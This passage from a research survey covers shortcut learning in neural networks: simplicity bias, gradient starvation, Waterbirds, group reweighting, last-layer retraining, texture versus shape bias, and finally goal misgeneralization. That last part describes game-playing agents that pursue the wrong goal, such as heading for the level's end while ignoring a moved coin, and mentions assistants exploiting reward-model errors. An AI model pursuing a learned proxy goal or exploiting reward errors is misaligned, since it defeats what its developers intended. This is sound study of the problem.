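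In their best-known experiment, each image in the first class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the second had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on 10,000 test images. When the researchers shuffled the digits between images, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. Shuffling the photographs did not change the networks' accuracy or confidence. One of the four, when trained on the photographs alone, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

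In practice the digit was also slightly more predictive, at 100% versus 95.4%, which could explain why networks relied on it. Another of their experiments rules out that explanation. Each input had one simple feature that could predict the label at most 95% of the time, and many complex features that could each predict it every time. The two classes alternated in seven bands along each complex feature, so a classifier needed several cuts to separate them. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the bands and scored 100%. Networks trained with the simple feature used only that feature and scored about 95%.

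The networks didn't learn the complex features, even though using them would have raised the test score by five points. This result therefore fits neither underspecification nor structural failure. A developer would have noticed the problem only by knowing that 100% was possible. Averaging the answers of several independently trained networks didn't solve it, because they all relied on the same feature.

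*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such evidence comes from partly artificial datasets, because researchers have no general definition of a feature. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) offers a measure that doesn't depend on counting pieces. Hermann and Lampinen put images through an untrained network with random weights and tested how well a linear classifier could read an object's shape, texture and colour from the network's internal activity. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture.

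This order predicted what happened in training. When colour and shape both gave the right label every time, the trained network represented colour much more clearly than shape. When shape was paired with texture, it represented shape more clearly. This gives some support to Cotra's guess that a network would recognize thneebs by their redness. A possible reason is that colour is easy to read even before training.

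Hermann and Lampinen also tested how much predictive accuracy a network gives up to use an easier feature. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one depended on a combination of digits that no single layer can compute. The hard feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. The network relied on it when the easy feature was close to useless, but relied on the easy feature instead when that was right 80% of the time.

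They used only 256 training examples, and the amount of data may matter a lot. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to writing the shortest message that lets someone reconstruct all the labels. The message has to describe the rule and then list its exceptions. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time, so that listing its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example. A complex feature that makes no mistakes but takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives the shorter message once there are more than about 2,100 examples. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

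The theory also implies that if the shortcut never fails in training, more data of the same kind will never make the complex feature worthwhile, because there are no mistakes to list. More data can even do harm. Kasetty and colleagues also identify cases in which a small dataset keeps a network from learning complex but unreliable cues.

### Gradient starvation

Networks learn available features early, which can stop them from learning others later. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which with two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the network's output favors the correct label. Each example's gradient is therefore scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5. Once one feature has made the network confident in the correct label for an example, that example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature.

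*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a case where common features slowed the learning of rare ones. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. The two-feature example meets this definition because changing the inputs from (3y, y) to (4y, y) lowers the weight on the small feature from 0.1 to about 0.06, although the small feature itself is unchanged.

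In one demonstration, two groups of points lay close together, and the network learned the curved boundary needed to separate them well. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just fit between them. The network now used only the horizontal position of the points, and its boundary ran very close to some of them. Training for longer, using a different architecture and adding standard safeguards against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

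Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling. Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, and spectral decoupling replaces it with a penalty for large outputs. In the paper's equations, this removes the term through which learning one feature slows the learning of another.

They tested the remedy, spectral decoupling, on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label 80% to 90% of the time in the training images but only 10% of the time in the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and one with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. A network trained on grey images scored 73%.

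The improved network had still learned to use colour. On coloured images without a digit, it did as badly as the ordinary network. But it was less confident about colour, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it. This was a structural failure, since colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. A developer who compared the two networks on held-out training images would have chosen the wrong one. Pezeshki and colleagues avoided this by tuning their settings on the test images, as is customary for this task, but they acknowledge that developers usually can't do this.

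### Trading predictivity for availability

When two noisy features each carry some information, the best possible classifier may use both, so using the less predictive one isn't always a mistake. Hermann and colleagues therefore generated artificial data for which they could calculate the best classifier. They then measured how much more a network relied on the available feature than that classifier did, a difference they call shortcut bias.

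When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on whichever one the researchers had made larger. Networks could also favor a feature that was right 85% of the time if it was large enough. The bias grew with the number of layers, and linear models had almost none.

This differs from the two-feature example, in which a linear model relied on the larger feature, because the features here are noisy. Noise produces many training examples on which the features disagree, and these examples determine the best weights. Making a feature three times larger then just reduces its weight to a third. In the two-feature example, the data don't determine the weights, so the outcome depends on the path gradient descent takes. Networks with nonlinear layers have a shortcut bias even when the data are noisy.

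Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of two quantities, the feature's size and how far apart the two classes are on it. By this rule, a feature that is right 85% of the time overtakes one that is right 90% of the time once it is about a quarter larger. The rule predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to, but not by how much, and its derivation uses several approximations.

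In pictures, the size of a feature is roughly the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them, which may be why classifiers often rely on grass or water.

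Later work suggests that a feature's availability does not depend on the feature alone. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as it becomes more predictive, so availability and predictiveness are hard to separate outside controlled experiments. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer method for adjusting weights, on images that contain a digit and a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because it concentrated on the more prominent digit. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both features at once. A bias towards prominent features therefore helps when the prominent feature is the right one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also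 cites evidence that strengthening simplicity bias can improve accuracy on image tasks.

Other training data can also change how available a feature is. This may explain why, in the grammar experiment, copying sentences with center embeddings led models to the hierarchical rule for questions. Tracking which verb belongs to which subject helps a model handle a sentence interrupted by a clause, and a model that does this already has most of what the hierarchical rule requires.

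### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test case for these ideas is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each kind are on the matching background.

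| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A standard network, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these images, had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60% on the worst of the four groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose little more than a point of average accuracy.

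In the two-feature example, a single counterexample moved the solution to the small feature. Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples, and the network classified all of them correctly in training. But a large network can fit a counterexample without learning what makes a bird a waterbird. It can memorize that particular picture, perhaps from the shape of a branch, which doesn't help it classify other waterbirds on land.

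Sagawa and colleagues then made memorizing harder with a much stronger penalty on large weights. Average test accuracy fell only slightly, to 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst group dropped to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every training example, and getting the exceptions wrong added the least to its training loss.

### What remains of the losing feature

A network that classifies birds by their background may still have learned to recognize birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. In the most extreme version, every training bird was on the matching background. The network trained on that version scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% on the worst group with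 grey backgrounds. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

These networks had also started from ImageNet training, which probably taught them a good deal about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit at the top and something harder below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks used only the digit and got every picture wrong in the worst group of conflicting pictures. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the activity near the end of each network. This classifier could accurately identify the lower half when it showed another pair of digits or an item of clothing.

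The exception was the original pairing of digits with cars and trucks, where the hard feature was much more complex than the easy one. Even there, accuracy was close to the best possible if 1% of the training digits contradicted the label. Hermann and Lampinen had found a less favourable case with their strings of ones and zeros, where they could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that were using it. A feature the network doesn't use can often still be recovered, but a developer can't count on this, especially when the shortcut is much simpler and always matches the label in training.

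### Reweighting the groups

The most direct fix is to give the exceptions more weight in training. A developer labels every training image with its group, such as "waterbird on land". The simplest method draws equally from all four groups, so the network trains on the 56 waterbirds on land as often as on the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues use a more adaptive method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which aims to minimize the loss on the worst-performing group. It keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group according to the size of the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the network in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups on which the network does badly therefore gain influence over training until the network improves on them.

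Reweighting the groups helps little if the network can memorize the whole training set, because the loss on every group is then close to zero and changing the weights has almost no effect. The table gives test accuracy on Waterbirds with and without measures to limit memorization.

| Training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
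| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With further tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88% for equal sampling. Equal sampling did not help on MNLI, the sentence dataset, where models could use negative words such as "never" as a shortcut because they often signal a contradiction. Its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

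Both methods require the developer to know what the shortcut is and to label it in every training example, though the labels needn't be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender. They replaced the gender labels with labels for whether the person wore lipstick and for four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% of ordinary training with the same penalty on weights. Neither method can help if the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, because it has no such examples to give more weight to.

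### Retraining the last layer

If the network has already learned to recognize birds, the developer may need to change only how it uses that knowledge. The last layer of a classifier combines the features that earlier layers have extracted, much as w₁ and w₂ combine the two numbers in the earlier example. Kirichenko and colleagues change it in four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the skewed data.
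2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Put a small set of new images through the frozen layers, with equal numbers from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on the results.

In the balanced set, the background doesn't predict the label, so giving it weight doesn't improve the new layer's predictions. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues had a higher starting point than Sagawa and colleagues because they used different training settings. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method takes only minutes on one processor, even for a dataset of more than a million images.

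Developers still have to know what the shortcut is, but they need group labels only for the small set. The original training data doesn't need to contain exceptions to the shortcut, as long as the small set does. The small set's images must also be new to the network, because reusing training images gave clearly worse results.

Retraining the last layer can't supply a feature the earlier layers never learned, and it may not remove the shortcut completely. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

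### Training models that disagree

A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can train several models that all fit the training data but rely on different features, and then choose among them. Simplicity bias can lead models trained from different random seeds to the same feature, so the training process has to push them to use different ones.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) do this through input gradients. A model's input gradient shows how its output would change with a small change to each part of the input. For a linear model, the gradient is the weights. The method penalizes any two models whose gradients point in similar directions, and the penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles. In the two-feature example, the weights (1/3, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so one model would use the large feature and the other the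 small one.

The weights (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.2) also satisfy the penalty, because they are at right angles. Both fit the training data, but each mixes the two features. The problem is much worse with images, which have thousands of dimensions, because models can satisfy the penalty just by relying on different single pixels. For this reason, the earlier method in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) needed a very large number of models. The 2022 version adds a second penalty for responding to changes that don't occur in natural images. It learns which changes are natural from unlabelled images, preferably including the kinds that the model will be used on later.

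Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to give the label. An ordinary network used only the handwritten digit. It scored 99.8% on test images where the digit determined the label, and about 50%, no better than guessing, where one of the other pictures determined it. Spectral decoupling did no better, probably because all four pictures always indicated the same label in training. With eight models and some further training, the new method averaged 85.4% across the four tests, provided someone picks the right model for each test. That is almost exactly what networks achieved when trained directly on each kind of test image.

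Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head must correctly label the training photographs, which in their running example show cows on grass and camels on sand. The network also receives unlabelled photographs from the setting where it will be used, which might include cows in the desert. On these, the method pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers, meaning that one head's answer gives no information about another's. It doesn't push them towards opposite answers, because a head that always contradicted a background classifier would still be relying on the background.

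Once one head classifies by animal and another by background, the developer has to choose between them. The method finds the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though one was sometimes enough. When the shortcut matched the label in every training example, their method did better with 4 labels than two other methods did with 128.

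This approach requires much less knowledge of the shortcut than reweighting does. The developer needs photographs in which the shortcut fails and someone who can label them correctly, but doesn't have to name the shortcut in advance. The number of models also matters. Teney and colleagues point out that a method with only two models would not work on their collages, which contain four separate features.

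### Choosing without the test score

All these repairs depend on information that ordinary held-out data can't provide. In the two-feature example, the weights (1/3, 0) and (0, 1) give the same total on every input of the form (3y, y), so no number of such inputs would help a developer choose between them. Lee and colleagues make the same argument for the whole near-optimal set. With the coloured digits, the wrong model would even score higher on held-out data.

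Lee and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no new photographs. Software highlights the part of an existing image that each head relies on, so that a person can see whether it is the animal or the grass, but the person has to know which one the head should rely on.

Published results can depend on more outside information than is apparent. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the validation images they used for tuning, and they warn that tuning would be harder with a skewed set. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly every method in this field uses group labels for tuning, even when it doesn't use them for training. A developer without such labels should expect worse results.

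The outside information also has to come from the setting where the model will be used. Teney and colleagues applied their method to recognizing tumours in tissue images from hospitals that weren't in the training data. Ordinary training scored 68.4% at these test hospitals, and the best of 12 models trained to differ from one another scored 82.5%. Accuracy at the original hospitals didn't indicate which model was best, and neither did accuracy at a separate group of new hospitals, where a different model usually scored highest. A sample of fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the test hospitals, 1% of the total, was enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

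## Texture and shape in image classifiers

In a photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur texture both indicate the right label. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built images in which shape and texture conflict. Standard networks mostly classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. The result became a well-known example of a network getting right answers in a way nobody intended. Later experiments mostly reproduce the finding but suggest that it means less than many readers assumed.

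### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks could recognize objects by shape alone, using silhouettes and line drawings that removed the texture. The networks did much worse than people, but they had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made images that looked more like photographs and combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

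They used style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the manner of another. A program runs a cat photograph and a close-up of elephant skin through a trained network. It records which patterns the network detects at each place in the cat photograph, and which patterns tend to occur together anywhere in the skin. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the layout matches the cat and the pattern statistics match the skin. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's wrinkled grey surface.

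A ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 71% to "tabby cat" for the original photograph and 81% to "Indian elephant" for the image of the skin. For the combined image, its top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

The full test had 1,280 such images, made from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories such as cat, bicycle and clock. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that no answer was right or wrong.

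The score, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that classifies 20 images by shape, 60 by texture and 20 as something else has a shape bias of 25%, because the measure excludes the last 20. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

### Training on paintings

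Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an object's surface texture no longer helps predict its label. To check this, they trained a network limited to image patches nine pixels wide. The correct label was among its top five predictions 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% on the repainted version.

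Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows how this training affected accuracy on ordinary photographs and a score for locating objects in a different dataset.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

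The 16-point loss in the second row is large, but the network was trained on paintings and tested on photographs, and adding photographs to the training data removed most of the loss. The network trained only on paintings also performed better than the ordinary one on nearly every kind of image distortion except blur, although it had not been trained on any of them.

Geirhos and colleagues took their results as evidence that networks and people can be equally accurate on photographs while using different strategies. They concluded that the preference for texture came from the ImageNet data, not the networks' design, because the same architecture learned to use shape when the training images changed. They suggested that the networks were using texture as a shortcut.

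### Where the preference comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of texture bias in ImageNet training. They first checked whether shape is harder for networks to learn than texture. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" differed only in size. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

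A more likely cause was the routine practice of training on random pieces of photographs. Developers usually show the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, enlarged to full size. Such a piece often cuts off the object's outline but still shows its surface. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. In another series of experiments, they kept the random pieces but made them larger, added blur, noise and colour changes, and trained for longer. Shape bias reached 62.2%, with accuracy of 71.1%.

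The training objective and the architecture mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, gave a shape bias of 37%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training on labels. But adding SimCLR's image alterations to training on labels raised its shape bias to 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for most of the difference. Replacing convolution with attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the image according to their content, barely changed shape bias.

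The networks had also learned more about shape than their outputs showed. A linear classifier using activations from near the end of ResNet-50 could identify the shape in a conflict image 66% of the time and the texture 81% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues later found much the same with birds and backgrounds.

A network can strongly prefer shape and still get a good test score, although ordinary training doesn't usually produce one. In both the painting and the cropping experiments, the networks with the highest shape bias lost accuracy, but Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They altered training images to follow the development of human vision, which is blurred and poor at detecting colour and contrast at birth and improves over years.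 On a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, their strongest version raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%).

### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A conflict test shows which of two cues a network follows when they disagree, but not how much it needs either cue on ordinary photographs, where they agree. In the example with two features of different sizes, the inputs are (3y, y) and the weights are (0.3, 0.1). The classifier follows the large feature in every conflict, so its preference for that feature is 100%. But setting the large feature to zero doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the total is then 0.1y, which still has the right sign.

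Conversely, a driver may follow road signs whenever they contradict the satnav but still depend on the satnav for most of the journey because there are few signs.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that discussions of texture bias have confused preference with reliance. They also object to the conflict images, because style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline along with texture. It also covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of the texture cue to detect. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

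Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

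| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

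The basic ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced but only 28% when local shape is disrupted. A newer training recipe raises the 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. Some other fairly recent networks still lose much of their accuracy when local shape is disrupted, and EfficientNet keeps 24%.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The claim they reject is stronger than the one made in 2018 by Geirhos and colleagues, who attributed texture bias to the training data. Burgert and colleagues also found that the features a network relies on vary with the subject matter. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and networks trained on medical images more on colour.

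### How far the revision goes

The most serious problem with comparing 80% and 28% is that the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference must account for some of the gap between the two columns. Comparisons down a column are safer because every network received the same treatment.

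Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing them onto the unshuffled image. With an eight-by-eight grid, the edges alone cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while the full shuffle cut it to 7%. For ConvNeXtV2, the figures were 91% and 35%. Disrupted shape therefore causes most of the accuracy loss in both networks, but the newer ConvNeXtV2 may do better partly because it tolerates false edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern training recipes alter images in ways that resemble their test.

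The choice of photographs also made the networks seem less dependent on texture. Most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, in only 16 broad categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of categories, but texture was clearly more important than the first test suggested. This makes sense because ImageNet includes many breeds of dog with similar outlines.

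Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticize both kinds of test. They asked people to name both cues in the original conflict images. People got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Boats and cars, for example, have few distinctive surface patterns. The low texture score makes the human shape bias of 96% hard to interpret, since people can't choose a texture they don't recognize.

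Their other main objection is that the formula measures only how often a network names the shape out of the times it names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise just because a network gets worse at recognizing texture. Kim and colleagues found a likely case of this in adversarial training, which trains networks on images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. It increased the preference for shape on the conflict images more than methods meant to encourage shape did, but when they tested each cue separately, it had not made networks better at recognizing shape or texture.

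To test shape and texture separately, Kim and colleagues made some images that contain only outlines and others that contain only rearranged patches of surface. They ranked all the categories by the network's output for each image and averaged 1/rank for the correct one, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, which doesn't look like much of a texture bias. Training on both ordinary and repainted images raised the shape score to 0.73 and lowered the texture score to 0.51.

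By this measure, the network did learn something about shape from the paintings. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, with less encouraging results. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form different objects, such as a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognizes both, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed this score. The network may have learned to use more of the outline without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

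Kim and colleagues also argue that Burgert and colleagues' method does not fully account for low-level texture and still depends on ratios. The first criticism is reasonable, because the filter leaves much of the texture in place. The second is only partly fair, because Burgert and colleagues report the effect of each cue separately, along with the original accuracy. Kim and colleagues add that the method failed to detect a shift towards shape in networks whose training should have produced one. But this assumes that the training worked as expected, which such a test is partly meant to check. The two groups agree that an ordinary ResNet-50 does not depend heavily on texture.

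The newer benchmark also has limitations. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. With less distinctive categories, none of the four training methods expected to favour shape had a statistically significant effect. The benchmark also measures what a network can recognize from one cue alone, not which cue it prefers when the two conflict or how much it relies on each in ordinary photographs.

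Ordinary ImageNet networks do classify the conflict images by texture more often than by shape, as the original study reported and Hermann and colleagues also found. The broader point about test scores also holds, and Burgert and colleagues provide better evidence for it. On their unaltered photographs, people scored 96.9% and the basic ResNet-50 scored 95.4%, but shuffling small pieces of the images reduced the network's accuracy far more than people's. However, the texture preference on conflict images doesn't show that these networks recognize everyday objects mainly by texture. Similarly, a test that sets an assistant's possible motives against each other doesn't by itself show which motive mainly drives its everyday behavior.

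### Transformers and models that use language

In Burgert and colleagues' test, an ordinary vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods. Researchers had expected vision transformers to be better at using overall shape, because they divide an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people in the test.

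Doshi and colleagues found a larger difference between two transformers of the same basic size. One, trained on labelled images, scored 76.4% on ImageNet and solved 24% of the anagram pairs. The other, a SigLIP model trained on images with text, scored 75.0% on ImageNet and solved 78% of the pairs. Because the models had different training data and objectives, this comparison doesn't show that a single training procedure was underspecified, as a comparison of random seeds can. It does show that a developer could have learned little about this ability from the accuracy figures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still favoured texture on conflict images, and that adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

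Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about a picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of these models from 2023 and early 2024 on the original conflict images. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. The CLIP network that many of them used to process images scored about 60% by itself.

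A model that prefers shape in these conflicts may still fail to find a shape elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tested models on scenes arranged to form a hidden abstract shape. GPT-4o named the shape in 15% of images, Llama 4 Scout in 12% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, even though they were prompted to look for it. A much smaller ResNet-50 trained on the infant-like images scored 36%.

Gavrikov and colleagues also examined which part of a vision-language model determines whether it answers by shape or texture. The image network passes on information about both cues, but the language model then assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. In one model, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture only 18% of the time.

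The wording of the question could change which cue determined a model's answer. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for effective prompts and raised one model's shape bias from 49% to 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two cues. The weights did not change, so a single shape bias figure for that model would reflect the prompt as well as the network. Instructions can shift people's answers to a similarly limited extent. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

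## From features to goals: game-playing agents and reward models

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature gives a wrong label, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning takes many actions to earn a reward, so it can skilfully pursue the wrong thing if that is what it has learned to seek. Reward models add a further problem, because post-training pushes an assistant towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

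### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged monsters and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

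An agent can do this and still pick up many coins, because the coin often lies in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Langosco's team found that their own agent missed the coin less often than an agent that treats the coin as invisible, so the coin may have attracted their agent slightly.

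When 2% of the training levels were counterexamples, with the coin placed randomly, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and adding more such levels strengthened the effect. The usual training set had 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000. An agent that ignored the coin would still get it in more than half of those levels, so it would lose only about 1% of the available reward. That loss was apparently enough to change what the agent learned. The Waterbirds network had memorized its counterexamples, but a whole game level may be harder to memorize than a photograph.

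In a maze experiment, agents needed more varied training before they stopped relying on location. The agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training, and it learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer worked perfectly, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

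In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels reversed this ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Keys were more common than rewards, which may have made "collect keys" easier to learn than "open chests".

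The results were consistent across several random seeds, which suggests that the networks' inductive bias determined which goal they learned. But different parts of a single agent could reflect different goals. The training method used two linked networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had been seeking the places the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall, but it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted the agent's behavior.

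### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reserve that term for cases where the training feedback was correct and the model remains capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal. "Capable" means that a little prompting or further training would get the model to do the task well. An agent that just walks into a wall doesn't count, because it has failed without pursuing a goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything, so it is similar to the behavioural definition of a target.

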